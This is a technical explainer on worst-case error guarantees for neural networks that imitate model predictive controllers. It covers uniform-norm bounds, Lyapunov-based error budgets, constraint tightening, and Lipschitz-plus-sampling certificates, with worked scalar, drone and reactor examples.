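# Worst-case error guarantees for neural-network controllers, and the limits of Lipschitz-based bounds

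## What a uniform-norm guarantee is

A feedback controller measures the state of a physical system and computes its next command. Engineers often have a controller whose stability they can prove but which runs too slowly, or needs too much memory, for the available hardware. They can train a neural network to imitate that controller and run the network instead, but the stability proof applies to the original. It carries over to the network only if the two controllers' commands stay within a known distance of each other at every state in the region of operation. This kind of bound is called a uniform-norm bound.

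### The controller and its replacement

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The input u is the quantity the controller sets, such as a motor torque. A model of the system is a map f with x⁺ = f(x, u), where x⁺ is the state one sampling period later. A feedback law κ assigns an input to every state. Substituting u = κ(x) into the model gives the closed loop x⁺ = f(x, κ(x)), in which the starting state determines every later state. Stability is a property of this closed loop.

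In most work on network controllers, the reference law κ (the trusted controller that the network imitates) is model predictive control (MPC). *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) describes how MPC works. The controller measures the state and searches for a sequence of N future inputs that minimises a cost along the predicted trajectory, subject to limits on states and inputs. It applies only the first input, then repeats the process at the next sampling time.

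Model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimization problem to find each input, which can take too long. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) simulated a chemical reactor with a sampling period of 0.1 s. Their MPC needed 0.71 s on average to find one input, which is too slow for real-time use, while the network that replaced it needed 3 ms. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) cut the mean time from 20.73 ms to 0.59 ms on a laptop. Their reactor needs a new input only every half minute, so the MPC was already fast enough, and the network's advantage is that it could run on much simpler hardware.

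For linear systems with a quadratic cost, engineers can also solve the problem in advance for all states. The result, explicit MPC, is a table of polyhedral regions, each with an affine formula, and the controller only has to look up the region that contains the current state. Fabiani and Goulart (2021) point out in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of states and constraints, so the table may not fit in memory. A neural network that approximates the same control law has a fixed number of weights, regardless of the number of regions.

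### The approximation error and the two infinities

Let κ_NN be the network controller and e(x) = κ_NN(x) − κ(x) its approximation error at state x. Some papers define the error with the opposite sign, which doesn't change its size. The closed loop under the network is x⁺ = f(x, κ(x) + e(x)), which is the closed loop under the reference law κ with a disturbance e(x) added to the input. If the reference loop is proven stable under every input disturbance up to some size, then the loop is also stable under any network whose error stays below that size. The largest size the proof covers is the error budget.

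The uniform norm of the error over a domain X is the supremum of ‖e(x)‖ over all x in X. The domain is normally compact, meaning closed and bounded, such as a box of permitted states. On such a domain the norm is finite however the network was trained. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) argues from the compactness of the state and input sets that a maximum error exists, but does not give its value. A trivial bound is always available. In the 2026 reactor example, the input lies between 1.00 and 1.50 mol/L, so a network whose output respects the same limits can never err by more than 0.50. The error budget there is 0.05, so a useful certificate, meaning a proved upper bound valid for every state, must be at least ten times smaller than the trivial bound.

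The symbol ∞ has two uses here. In the uniform norm, also called the L^∞ norm, it refers to the supremum over states. In the ∞-norm of a vector, it refers to the largest absolute value among the entries, which measures the error at a single state when the controller has several inputs. The vector norm can be chosen independently of the supremum over states. Hertneck and colleagues require the ∞-norm of e(x) to stay below their budget at all relevant states, while Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen allow any p-norm and compute with the Euclidean one. For an error of (0.03, −0.04) at some state, the ∞-norm is 0.04, the Euclidean norm 0.05 and the 1-norm 0.07. A budget in one norm therefore has to be converted before it can be compared with a certificate in another. With four inputs, for example, guaranteeing a Euclidean bound of 0.05 requires an ∞-norm bound of 0.025. With a single input,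 as in both reactors, all these vector norms equal the absolute value of the error, so the uniform norm is the supremum of that value over states.

### Why a small average error proves little

Training minimises an average, usually the mean squared error over the samples. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The network's mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large.

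Two networks can have the same score on a common quality measure but very different largest errors. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen trained one network for their reactor and another for the vertical motion of a drone. On fresh validation points, both networks reproduced 99.99% of the variation in the data (an R² score of 0.9999). Yet the largest error at the training points was 0.3% of the input range for the reactor and 3.2% for the drone.

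The largest error found in a test is only a lower bound on the supremum, because a test covers finitely many states. Recording it instead of the mean therefore still doesn't give a worst-case guarantee. For the reactor network, the largest error was 0.00086 over 16,000 states visited in simulation and 0.00138 over the 6.4 million training points.

Random testing can miss a large error if it is confined to a small region. Suppose the domain is [−1, 1]⁴, which has volume 2⁴ = 16, and the error is zero everywhere except inside one cube of width 0.02, where it rises to 1. The cube has volume 0.02⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is 10⁻⁸ of the domain. A million independent uniform samples all miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99, and an even chance of at least one hit takes about 69 million samples. The mean absolute error is at most 10⁻⁸, but the uniform norm of the error is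 1.

A very small network can produce this error. A ReLU network is one whose neurons compute max(0, z). Three such neurons make a tent of height 1 and width 0.02:

t(s) = 100 · [max(0, s + 0.01) − 2 max(0, s) + max(0, s − 0.01)].

One more neuron combines four tents, one for each coordinate, into max(0, t(x₁) + t(x₂) + t(x₃) + t(x₄) − 3). Since no tent exceeds 1, the sum can exceed 3 only where all four are positive, that is, only inside the cube. At the cube's centre the output is 4 − 3 = 1. Thirteen neurons are enough to hide this spike in an otherwise perfect controller.

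Berner and colleagues use bumps like this one in their proof. They show that, given m sample points, the domain has room for a bump that every sample misses. The sampled values are then the same as if the target were zero, so a learning algorithm returns the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in at least one. The argument still holds if the algorithm chooses each sample based on earlier ones. For ReLU networks with 15 inputs, 7 layers of width up to 45 and weights of size at most 2, guaranteeing a uniform accuracy of 1/1024 would take more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

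The theorem concerns the worst target in the class, and it covers an algorithm whose only prior information about the target is the architecture and the weight limits. Berner and colleagues note that extra knowledge of the target may make it possible to avoid the theorem's limits. A designer who imitates an MPC law has such knowledge, because the optimisation problem behind the law is known and, for many laws, limits how fast the input can change with the state.

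### Lipschitz constants and piecewise-affine laws

A function g has Lipschitz constant L on X if ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X. The constant is global when X is the whole domain and local when the inequality holds only on a smaller region. The error on the missed cube is zero at the faces, and the centre is 0.01 from the nearest face, so the error at the centre is at most 0.01 · L. A peak of 1 therefore needs L ≥ 100. If someone has proved that the error has Lipschitz constant 5, no bump of that width can rise above 0.05, whether or not a sample falls inside it.

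A ReLU network is piecewise affine. The states that produce the same pattern of positive and zero neurons form a polyhedron, and on it the network is an affine map, K_i x + k_i. The network's Lipschitz constant there is the norm of the matrix K_i, and on a convex domain its global constant is the largest of these norms. In the thirteen-neuron example, the slope is zero on all but a tiny part of the domain, and inside the cube it has four entries of ±100, with Euclidean norm 200. The global constant is 200 because of a region that fills less than 10⁻⁸ of the domain's volume.

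The MPC law of a linear system with quadratic cost is piecewise affine too, and so is its difference from a ReLU network. A nonlinear MPC law need not be Lipschitz and may even jump from one input to another at states where two plans are both optimal. At a jump of size J, any continuous network has a uniform error of at least J/2, because its outputs on the two sides are almost equal while the targets differ by J. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues assumed a global Lipschitz constant for the MPC law in 2025. The 2026 framework requires only local constants, each valid on a neighbourhood in which the same constraints remain active.

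### Three claims that go by the name of guarantee

Papers on network controllers use the word "guarantee" for statements of quite different strength.

The strongest guarantee is an error bound proved for all states. Fabiani and Goulart compute the exact worst-case error between a ReLU network and a linear MPC law by solving an optimisation problem over the whole domain. If the solver's answer is right, no state in the domain has a larger error.

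A probabilistic bound applies to most states or most trajectories. Hertneck and colleagues simulated the closed loop from 34,980 random starting states and checked whether the error stayed within budget throughout each trajectory. It did in 99.87% of them. They conclude, with 99% confidence, that the network stays within budget for at least 99% of starting states drawn from the same distribution. The claim is sound as stated, but it would be false for all states, because about 45 of the tested trajectories broke the bound.

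A conditional bound is derived rigorously, but from a constant that was only estimated. Alsmeier and colleagues derive their reactor's bound of 0.05 from the spacing of the training points and two Lipschitz constants. They bound the network's constant analytically, at 3.4999, but estimate the MPC law's constant at 3.1531 from finite differences at 10,000 points. Sampled slopes show only that the true constant is at least about that large, whereas the theorem needs an upper bound on it. As with the missed cube, 10,000 random points have a 0.90 probability of missing a steep region that fills one part in 100,000 of the domain. The estimate may well be correct, and the errors observed in simulation were far below 0.05, but the bound is still unproved.

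A conditional bound does no harm as long as it is clearly labeled as conditional. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) covers controllers whose output solves a fixed-point equation, and its problem statement requires a certified bound or else "a clearly labeled simulation estimate".

### A good network exists, but is it this one?

Papers often justify the choice of a neural network by the universal approximation theorem, under which a sufficiently wide network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a compact domain to any uniform accuracy. The uniform norm is the right one for a worst-case guarantee, but the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist and gives no error bound for the weights found by training. Hertneck and colleagues write that networks can achieve such accuracy "in principle", but that the required number of hidden units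 is unknown and training typically finds only local optima.

Sharper existence theorems do not narrow the gap between proving that a network exists and training one. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) derives explicit widths and depths at which some ReLU network meets a prescribed error bound against a linear MPC law and keeps the closed loop convergent. A designer can use this result to choose a sufficient network size. How to train a network that meets the bound is, in the paper's words, "beyond the scope of this work".

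Experiments suggest that the gap matters. *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (Adcock and Dexter, 2020) reports that fully connected ReLU networks trained on standard test functions typically reached no more than four correct digits, even when the functions were extremely smooth. A polynomial method reached six or seven digits on the extremely smooth functions, and the paper proves that a suitably constructed and trained network could match it.

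Part of the shortfall comes from having too little information about the function, which a better optimiser cannot fix. Suppose that networks with n nonzero weights can approximate a function of d variables with uniform error n^(−α). *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) shows that if this is all one knows about the function, guaranteeing a uniform error ε takes on the order of ε^(−d) samples, however large α is. The guaranteed error can therefore shrink much more slowly with the number of samples than the approximation error does with the number of weights. In four dimensions, halving the guaranteed error multiplies the number of samples by sixteen. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) sharpens the earlier paper's limit for averaged errors, which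 is milder. If N is the number of samples, the best guaranteed error in the L^p norm shrinks no faster than N raised to the power −(1/p + 1/d). The exponent is about −1/p in high dimension, compared with −1/d for the uniform norm.

A certificate must therefore be based on an analysis of the trained network itself, or on conditions that someone checks on it after training. The 2026 reactor study includes such a check. It uses a lemma that, for any finite data set and any accuracy, some network fits the data that closely, and it separately assumes that training finds such a network. Its procedure ends by measuring the trained network's largest error on the training set and comparing it with the limit the design requires.

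### Error against a reference law and range of the output

Bounding how far a network's output can lie from the reference law is similar to finding which values the network can output, but the two verification problems serve different needs. *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* (2022) treats the first in general form, as the worst-case error of a trained network over a compact input set. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) addresses the second, seeking the global minimum and maximum of a function of the output over a box of inputs, without a reference law.

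A network can have the same output range as the reference law and still have a large error. For example, the one-dimensional system x⁺ = x + 0.5u on [−1, 1] with reference law κ(x) = −x has the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. A network that computes κ_NN(x) = x has the same output range, [−1, 1], and satisfies any input limit that the reference satisfies. But its uniform error is 2, and under its control the state grows by half at every step.

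A bound on the range of a controller's output is enough to prove that it never commands more torque than the motor can deliver, but carrying over the reference law's stability proof requires a bound on the error, κ_NN − κ. When the reference law can itself be written as a ReLU network, as it can for linear MPC, the error is the output of one larger network, so any method that bounds the range of that network's output also bounds the error.

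## How much error the stability proof can tolerate

The error budget depends mainly on how strongly the reference loop pulls the state back towards the origin, which is easiest to see in a system with one state.

### One state, one input

Consider x⁺ = 1.2x + u. Without control, the state grows by 20% at each step. The reference law κ(x) = −0.7x turns this into x⁺ = 0.5x, so the state halves at each step. A network with approximation error e(x) applies u = −0.7x + e(x), and the closed loop becomes

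x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x).

If |e(x)| ≤ ε at every state, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + ε. Applying this inequality k times gives

|x_k| ≤ 0.5^k |x_0| + ε(1 + 0.5 + … + 0.5^(k−1)) ≤ 0.5^k |x_0| + 2ε.

The effect of the starting state decays to zero, leaving the state at most 2ε from the origin in the limit. This distance is called the ultimate bound. For any radius larger than 2ε, the state comes within that radius of the origin after finitely many steps and stays there. No smaller bound holds for every error of size ε. If e(x) = ε at all states, every trajectory converges to the equilibrium x = 2ε, which solves x = 0.5x + ε.

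The factor 2 comes from how fast the reference loop shrinks the state. If the loop multiplies the state by a at each step, with 0 ≤ a < 1, the ultimate bound is ε/(1 − a). A weaker control law, κ(x) = −0.25x, gives a = 0.95 and an ultimate bound of 20ε, ten times as large for the same network error.

Control theorists call a system input-to-state stable if its trajectories satisfy an inequality of this kind:

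‖x_k‖ ≤ β(‖x_0‖, k) + σ(largest disturbance),

where β shrinks to zero as k grows, and σ is zero for a zero disturbance and increases with the disturbance's size. In the example, β is 0.5^k |x_0| and σ is 2ε.

The example so far tolerates an error of any size, because the reference loop halves the state whatever its value. Real proofs cover only a bounded domain. If the proof holds only for states in [−1, 1], the state must never leave that interval. This requires 0.5 · 1 + ε ≤ 1, so the error can be at most 0.5. A constant error of 0.6 would drive the state towards 1.2, outside the domain.

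### From a Lyapunov decrease to an error budget

For systems with many states, a Lyapunov function V takes the place of |x|. Fabiani and Goulart use the optimal cost of a linear MPC problem as V. For constants c₁ < c₂, it satisfies

c₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂‖x‖² and V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − c₁‖x‖²

under the reference law. Since ‖x‖² is at least V(x)/c₂, each step multiplies V by at most γ = 1 − c₁/c₂, a number below 1.

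The network shifts the next state by Be(x), where B is the matrix through which the input enters the linear model. The shift has size at most ‖B‖ε. Let Ω_c be the set of states with V(x) ≤ c, where c is the largest level for which this set fits inside the state limits, and let L_V be a Lipschitz constant of V on Ω_c. Under the network, V then satisfies

V(x⁺) ≤ γV(x) + L_V‖B‖ε.

Now take a lower level b. From a state with V(x) ≤ b, the next value of V is at most γb + L_V‖B‖ε, and this does not exceed b as long as

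b ≥ L_V‖B‖ε/(1 − γ).

The set Ω_b then traps every trajectory that enters it, so it plays the part of the interval [−2ε, 2ε]. The trap must be smaller than Ω_c, and the condition b < c gives the error budget:

ε < (1 − γ)c/(L_V‖B‖).

To guarantee a speed of convergence as well, the designer picks a number ρ between γ and 1 and replaces 1 − γ with ρ − γ in both formulas. Outside Ω_b, each step then multiplies V by at most ρ. A ρ closer to 1 gives a larger budget but slower guaranteed convergence. Fabiani and Goulart set ρ = 0.9999 for six systems of masses joined by springs and dampers, and obtained budgets between 0.47 and 1.78 for inputs limited to ±1. At that rate, the proof guarantees only that V halves within about 6,900 steps, although the simulated trajectories almost coincided with those of the MPC. Springs and dampers bring such masses to rest without any control, which helps explain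 the large budgets. The budgets are also conditional on the paper's numerical estimates of c and L_V.

The budget and the ultimate bound both depend on the choice of V. In the scalar example on [−1, 1], V(x) = |x| gives γ = 0.5 and L_V = 1, and the formula returns the exact budget of 0.5. With V(x) = x², γ is 0.25 and L_V is 2, so the budget falls to 0.375. The ultimate bound worsens more. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives x² ≤ 0.0267, or |x| ≤ 0.163, whereas the true bound is 0.02. The formula's bound is loose because L_V = 2 is the slope of x² at the edge of the domain, and the slope near the origin is much smaller. Repeating the argument inside each new set, with a smaller L_V each time, brings the bound on |x| down towards 0.027.

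Fabiani and Goulart suggest that their budget is not conservative in one sense, because an adversarially placed error that exceeds it by any amount could conceivably prevent convergence. The scalar system is a counterexample for quadratic V. An error between 0.375 and 0.5 exceeds the computed budget but can never push the state out of the domain.

Polyhedral Lyapunov functions grow linearly, like |x|, and so avoid this loss. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) uses them for linear systems whose matrices vary unpredictably within known limits. Its function Ψ(x) is the factor by which a fixed polytope S must be scaled to put x on its boundary, and the reference law multiplies Ψ by at most λ < 1 at each step, whichever matrices occur. Since Ψ(x + d) ≤ Ψ(x) + Ψ(d), a shift d caused by the network's error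 cannot take the state out of S if Ψ(d) ≤ 1 − λ. The size of the trap is then proportional to the error, as in the scalar example.

Neither argument ensures that the network respects the input limits. If each input has its own limits, clipping the network's output to those limits is enough. The reference input already lies within them, so clipping never increases the network's error relative to it.

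### Why the bound must hold at every state

The proof is by induction. At a state in Ω_c the error is at most ε, so the next state also lies in Ω_c, where the error is again at most ε. The proof no longer holds if the error exceeds ε at even one state in Ω_c.

A large error can do harm even if it is confined to a tiny region. The approximation error depends on the state and helps to determine the next state, so the loop can return to the same bad region at every step. If the error were a disturbance that struck at random, it would be reasonable to expect little harm, because the system would rarely be in that region.

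An error confined to a small part of the domain can keep the state as far from the origin as a constant error of the same size. In the scalar loop x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x) on [−2, 2], suppose the error is 0.5 for x between 0.98 and 1.02 and zero elsewhere, apart from narrow ramps that keep it continuous. The bad region fills 1% of the domain, and the mean error is about 0.005. Inside the region, the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5, which maps [0.98, 1.02] into [0.99, 1.01], so a trajectory that enters never leaves. From x = 2, the reference law would take the state through 1, 0.5 and 0.25 towards zero, but under the network it reaches 1 and stays there. That distance equals the ultimate bound for a uniform error of 0.5, which is 2 · 0.5 = 1. About 98% of starting states still converge to the origin.

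Fabiani and Goulart think the worst error is unlikely to fall at such an unfavourable state in practice, but they see no way to rule it out.

### Why a small uniform error does not bring the state to the origin

A uniform bound guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of the origin, and the state may never get any closer. Suppose the error equals x for |x| ≤ ε and stays at ε or −ε beyond that. Two ReLU neurons and a constant produce it:

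e(x) = max(0, x + ε) − max(0, x − ε) − ε.

The uniform norm of this error is ε, which can be arbitrarily small. Near the origin, the network outputs −0.7x + x = 0.3x, which pushes the state away from zero, and the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.5x. A trajectory that starts at ε/100 passes ε after twelve steps. From there the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + ε, and the state converges to 2ε. Every trajectory that starts away from zero converges to 2ε or −2ε. The origin is therefore unstable, even though the network is accurate to within ε everywhere.

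What went wrong is the slope of the error, which is 1 at the origin. Fabiani and Goulart therefore add a second condition, on the error's Lipschitz constant near the origin. In that region no limit is active and the linear MPC law reduces to u = Kx with a fixed matrix K. The closed-loop matrix Ā = A + BK, where A describes the uncontrolled system, satisfies ‖Ā^k‖ ≤ Cλ^k for some C > 0 and λ < 1. If e(0) = 0 and the error has Lipschitz constant L_e, then ‖e(x)‖ ≤ L_e‖x‖, so the disturbance fades as the state approaches the origin. Adding up the effects of all past errors, they show that the state converges exponentially to the origin if

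L_e < −λ ln λ/(C‖B‖).

In the scalar example, with λ = 0.5 and C = 1, the right-hand side is 0.35. A direct calculation gives |x⁺| ≤ (0.5 + L_e)|x|, so any L_e below 0.5 is enough. The proof gives a lower threshold because it uses an exponential estimate, but the difference nearly vanishes for slow loops. At λ = 0.95, the proof gives 0.049 and the direct calculation gives 0.050.

Their main theorem combines the two conditions. If the uniform error is within the budget, every trajectory that starts in Ω_c enters the trap Ω_b. If Ω_b also lies inside the region where the MPC law is linear, and the error's slope is small enough on Ω_b, the trajectory then converges to the origin. A more accurate network has a smaller trap, so the slope condition has to hold on a smaller set. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and two of the six trained networks failed it even though their simulated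 trajectories converged.

The proof needs e(0) = 0, which training does not ensure. If κ(0) = 0, the designer can make e(0) zero by subtracting the network's output at the origin from its output everywhere. This leaves the slope unchanged and at most doubles the uniform error. Without the correction, the scalar loop with L_e < 0.5 still settles at a single point, at most |e(0)|/(0.5 − L_e) from the origin.

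The proof uses the Lipschitz constant only to obtain ‖e(x)‖ ≤ L_e‖x‖, so proving a bound of that form directly would be enough. For example, the error e(x) = 0.1x · sin(100x) has slopes above 9 on [−1, 1], so it fails the Lipschitz condition on that interval. But its size never exceeds 0.1|x|, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.6|x| and the state converges to zero. If a designer can prove only |e(x)| ≤ ε₀ + q|x| with q < 0.5, the ultimate bound is ε₀/(0.5 − q).

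A third remedy is to stop using the network near the origin. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* defines a terminal set by xᵀPx ≤ α, where P is a positive definite matrix. Inside this set, a linear law u = Kx keeps the state in the set and drives it to the origin. The controller computes xᵀPx at each step and uses the network outside the set and the linear law inside, so the network only has to bring the state into the set. In the scalar example, the designer could switch to u = −0.7x at any radius larger than 2ε. The linear law adds very little computation, but the input can jump at the switch, and the paper warns of a transient shock.

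### Leaving room for the error in the MPC design

State limits need separate treatment because the optimal trajectory often runs along a limit. Ordinary MPC will plan that trajectory, and even a small input error can then push the state across the limit. Robust MPC avoids this through constraint tightening, which means planning with stricter limits than the real ones. The designer first chooses the tolerated error ε, then builds the controller to withstand it.

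Alsmeier and colleagues first convert the input error into a disturbance on the state. If L_u is the Lipschitz constant of the model f with respect to the input, an input error of size ε moves the next state by at most L_u ε. If L_x is the constant with respect to the state, a deviation that already exists grows by at most the factor L_x at each step. After n steps, the actual state can therefore differ from the planned one by

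r_n = L_u ε(1 + L_x + … + L_x^(n−1)) = L_u ε(L_x^n − 1)/(L_x − 1).

The planned state at step n must stay at least r_n inside the state limits, and every planned input must stay at least ε inside the input limits.

These margins also ensure that the MPC problem still has a solution at the next step. The controller can reuse the rest of its old plan from a starting state that is off by at most L_u ε. After i further steps, this deviation has grown to at most L_x^i L_u ε. The old plan kept a margin of r_(i+1) at that point, the new one needs only r_i, and the difference between the two is exactly L_x^i L_u ε. At the end of the plan, a terminal law takes over. It must bring every state with V_T(x) ≤ α into the smaller region V_T(x) ≤ α_v in one step, where V_T is the cost assigned to the final planned state. The gap between the two regions has to absorb the last deviation, which requires

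L_u ε ≤ (α − α_v)/(L_v L_x^(N−1)),

where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of V_T and N is the number of planned steps. If L_x exceeds 1, the tolerable error shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

The drone example of Alsmeier and colleagues shows what the margins cost. The state consists of altitude, with a permitted range of 60 m, and vertical velocity, with a range of 50 m/s. The thrust lies between −30 and 30 N, and the error bound is 3 N. With L_x = 1.05, L_u = 0.05, a horizon of 30 steps and a small external disturbance of 0.001, the margin at step 29 is

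r_29 = (1.05²⁹ − 1)/0.05 · (0.05 · 3 + 0.001) ≈ 9.41.

The margin applies at both ends of each range. The paper puts the total loss at 18.7, which is 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. (Twice 9.41 is 18.8. The difference comes from how the paper scales the external disturbance.) The paper calls this tightening substantial. Its choice of horizon is a compromise, because a longer horizon looks further ahead but loses more of the state range.

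Much of this loss comes from the Lipschitz constants, not the drone. A thrust error of 3 N changes the velocity of the 1 kg drone by at most 0.15 m/s in one 0.05 s step, so after 29 steps the velocity is off by at most 4.35 m/s. Summing these velocity errors gives an altitude error of at most about 3.05 m, and drag only reduces both. Margins of this size would cut the altitude range by 10% and the velocity range by 17%. The Lipschitz formula is looser because it allows every deviation to grow by 5% per step, whatever its direction.

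The terminal condition appears to fail for the drone's published values. With α_v = 100 and the paper's terminal cost, an error of 3 N over 30 steps requires α to be at least about 209. A drone at rest 1.67 m from its target altitude has a terminal cost of about that size, and the proof requires a terminal law that can bring it below 100 in one step. No law can do this. The model updates altitude from the current velocity, so thrust cannot change the altitude within that step, and the terminal cost is then at least 145 whatever velocity the drone acquires. All 100 simulated trajectories converged without violating a limit, so the problem is in the proof rather than the observed behaviour. A smaller error bound or a shorter horizon would make the condition easier to meet.

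The margins grow because the predictions use fixed future inputs and leave out the feedback that will correct deviations. In the scalar system, L_x is 1.2, and ten steps of fixed inputs give a margin of 26ε. If the prediction includes the feedback −0.7x, deviations halve at each step and the margin never exceeds 2ε. Tube MPC builds on this idea by adding a second feedback law that keeps the actual state near the planned one. Alsmeier and colleagues mention tube MPC as a possible improvement but note that the second law helps only if it makes deviations contract, which requires further proof for a nonlinear system.

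*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses tube MPC in this way for linear systems. The network inherits stability if its worst-case error fits inside the disturbance set the tube was designed for. The paper also proposes stability conditions that are checked directly by optimisation. In the paper's experiments, these conditions certified more networks than the two conditions of Fabiani and Goulart, but required more computation.

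### Choosing an error bound does not prove it

Constraint tightening takes the bound ε as given, as do the theorems on constraint satisfaction and stability in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*. For its example, a system with two states and an input between −2 and 2, the paper sets the bound at 0.00026 in advance so that the cost is certain to decrease everywhere outside the terminal set. This is 0.0065% of the input range, compared with 5% for the drone and 10% for the reactor of Alsmeier and colleagues.

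Because the bound is so small, the tightening shrinks the state limits by only about 0.02% and makes only 95 points on a fine grid of starting states infeasible. Training a network to meet the bound is harder, and even one with eight hidden layers of up to 512 neurons did not meet it everywhere. Of 100,000 trajectories from random starting states, about 91% passed the paper's test, which requires the error to stay within the bound until the state reaches the terminal set. According to the paper, this implies with very high confidence that at least 90.5% of starting states would pass.

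The paper therefore neither computes the uniform error nor proves a bound on it. The roughly 9% of trajectories that failed the test also indicate that the assumed bound is false for this network, so the stability theorem does not cover the whole domain. In a separate test, all 500,000 simulated trajectories converged without violating a constraint, which suggests that the true tolerance is well above 0.00026. Proving a larger tolerance would make the error requirement easier for the network to meet.

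## Certifying the error from samples and a Lipschitz constant

A designer can prove that a trained network stays within its error budget by measuring the error at finitely many states and bounding how much it can grow between them. To measure the error, the designer solves the MPC problem at each sampled state and compares the solution with the network's output. Lipschitz constants bound the growth. Similar arguments are common well beyond network controllers. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of extending conclusions from recorded data to unseen behaviour, and lists Lipschitz continuity as one of three main sources of such guarantees, along with statistics and structural properties such as monotonicity.

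### The bound and its proof

Let ε_D be the largest error at the sampled states, and let δ be the covering radius, the largest distance from any state in the domain X to its nearest sample. If the reference law has Lipschitz constant L_κ on X and the network has L_NN, then

sup ‖e(x)‖ ≤ ε_D + (L_κ + L_NN)δ.

To prove this, take any state x and let x_i be its nearest sample, so that ‖x − x_i‖ ≤ δ. Adding and subtracting the two controllers' outputs at x_i splits the error into three parts:

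κ_NN(x) − κ(x) = [κ_NN(x) − κ_NN(x_i)] + [κ_NN(x_i) − κ(x_i)] + [κ(x_i) − κ(x)].

By the triangle inequality, the size of the sum is at most the sum of the sizes:

‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖κ_NN(x) − κ_NN(x_i)‖ + ‖κ_NN(x_i) − κ(x_i)‖ + ‖κ(x_i) − κ(x)‖.

The network's Lipschitz constant bounds the first term, the sample error bounds the middle one, and the reference law's constant bounds the last:

‖e(x)‖ ≤ L_NN‖x − x_i‖ + ε_D + L_κ‖x − x_i‖ ≤ ε_D + (L_κ + L_NN)δ.

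Since x was arbitrary, the bound holds for the supremum.

In the scalar loop of the previous section, the reference law −0.7x has L_κ = 0.7 and the budget on [−1, 1] is 0.5. Ten samples at −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9 have a covering radius of 0.1. If a network with L_NN = 0.9 differs from the reference law by at most 0.02 at these samples, its uniform error is at most 0.02 + (0.7 + 0.9) · 0.1 = 0.18, well within the budget.

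No smaller bound follows from ε_D, δ and the two Lipschitz constants alone. Suppose the error at every sample is ε_D and, away from each sample in either direction, the reference law falls with slope L_κ while the network rises with slope L_NN. The error midway between evenly spaced samples then equals the bound.

Alsmeier and colleagues proved the bound for MPC laws in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* and used it to decide how densely to sample. Setting the right-hand side equal to the budget ε and solving for the radius gives

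δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_κ + L_NN).

If the sample error is ε_D and the tolerance is ε, only ε − ε_D is left for the error to grow between samples. If ε_D reaches ε, no amount of data is enough to certify the tolerance.

Reducing either the sample error or the network's Lipschitz constant allows sparser data. For an inverted pendulum, Alsmeier and colleagues therefore trained one network to match both the value and the derivative of the MPC law, and penalised large weights. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the largest sample error from 3.231 to 1.823 and the network's Lipschitz constant from 384.01 to 207.66. The paper does not compute a certified bound for the pendulum, and its 350 samples are too few for a useful one. The domain has an area of 8π ≈ 25.1, so 350 discs can cover it only if their radius is at least 0.151. The network's Lipschitz constant alone then adds more than 31 N·m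 to the bound, while gravity exerts at most 9.81 N·m on this pendulum.

### From a budget to a trained network

The formula for δ contains two properties of a network that does not exist when the designer collects the data. Alsmeier and colleagues deal with this in their 2026 procedure by setting limits on both in advance and checking them after training:

1. Choose the budget ε and a smaller limit ε_D for the sample error, based on experience or a trial network.
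2. Design a robust MPC that tolerates input errors up to ε, with tightened constraints.
3. Fix L_κ for the resulting law and a limit L_NN for the network.
4. Estimate the set of states from which the MPC problem has a solution, compute δ, and cover the set with samples whose covering radius η is at most δ.
5. Label the samples by solving the MPC problem at each one.
6. Train the network on the labels while keeping its Lipschitz constant below the limit.
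7. Check the largest sample error and the network's constant against their limits.

If a network fails the final check, the designer can train another on the same data. Changing the budget takes more work because it changes the tightened constraints and therefore the MPC law, so the designer then needs a new Lipschitz constant and new labels.

### The reactor example

The 2026 paper applies the procedure to a simulated tank reactor. The state consists of four concentrations, each between 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L, and the input is the concentration of one substance in the feed. The MPC horizon is ten steps of half a minute each.

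Of the budget of 0.05, the designers reserved 0.01 for the sample error. They estimated L_κ = 3.1531 for the MPC law and limited the network to L_NN = 3.5, which a rescaling of the weights enforced during training. The required covering radius is

δ = (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.1531 + 3.5) = 0.04/6.6531 = 0.0060122 mol/L,

or 1.5% of each concentration's range.

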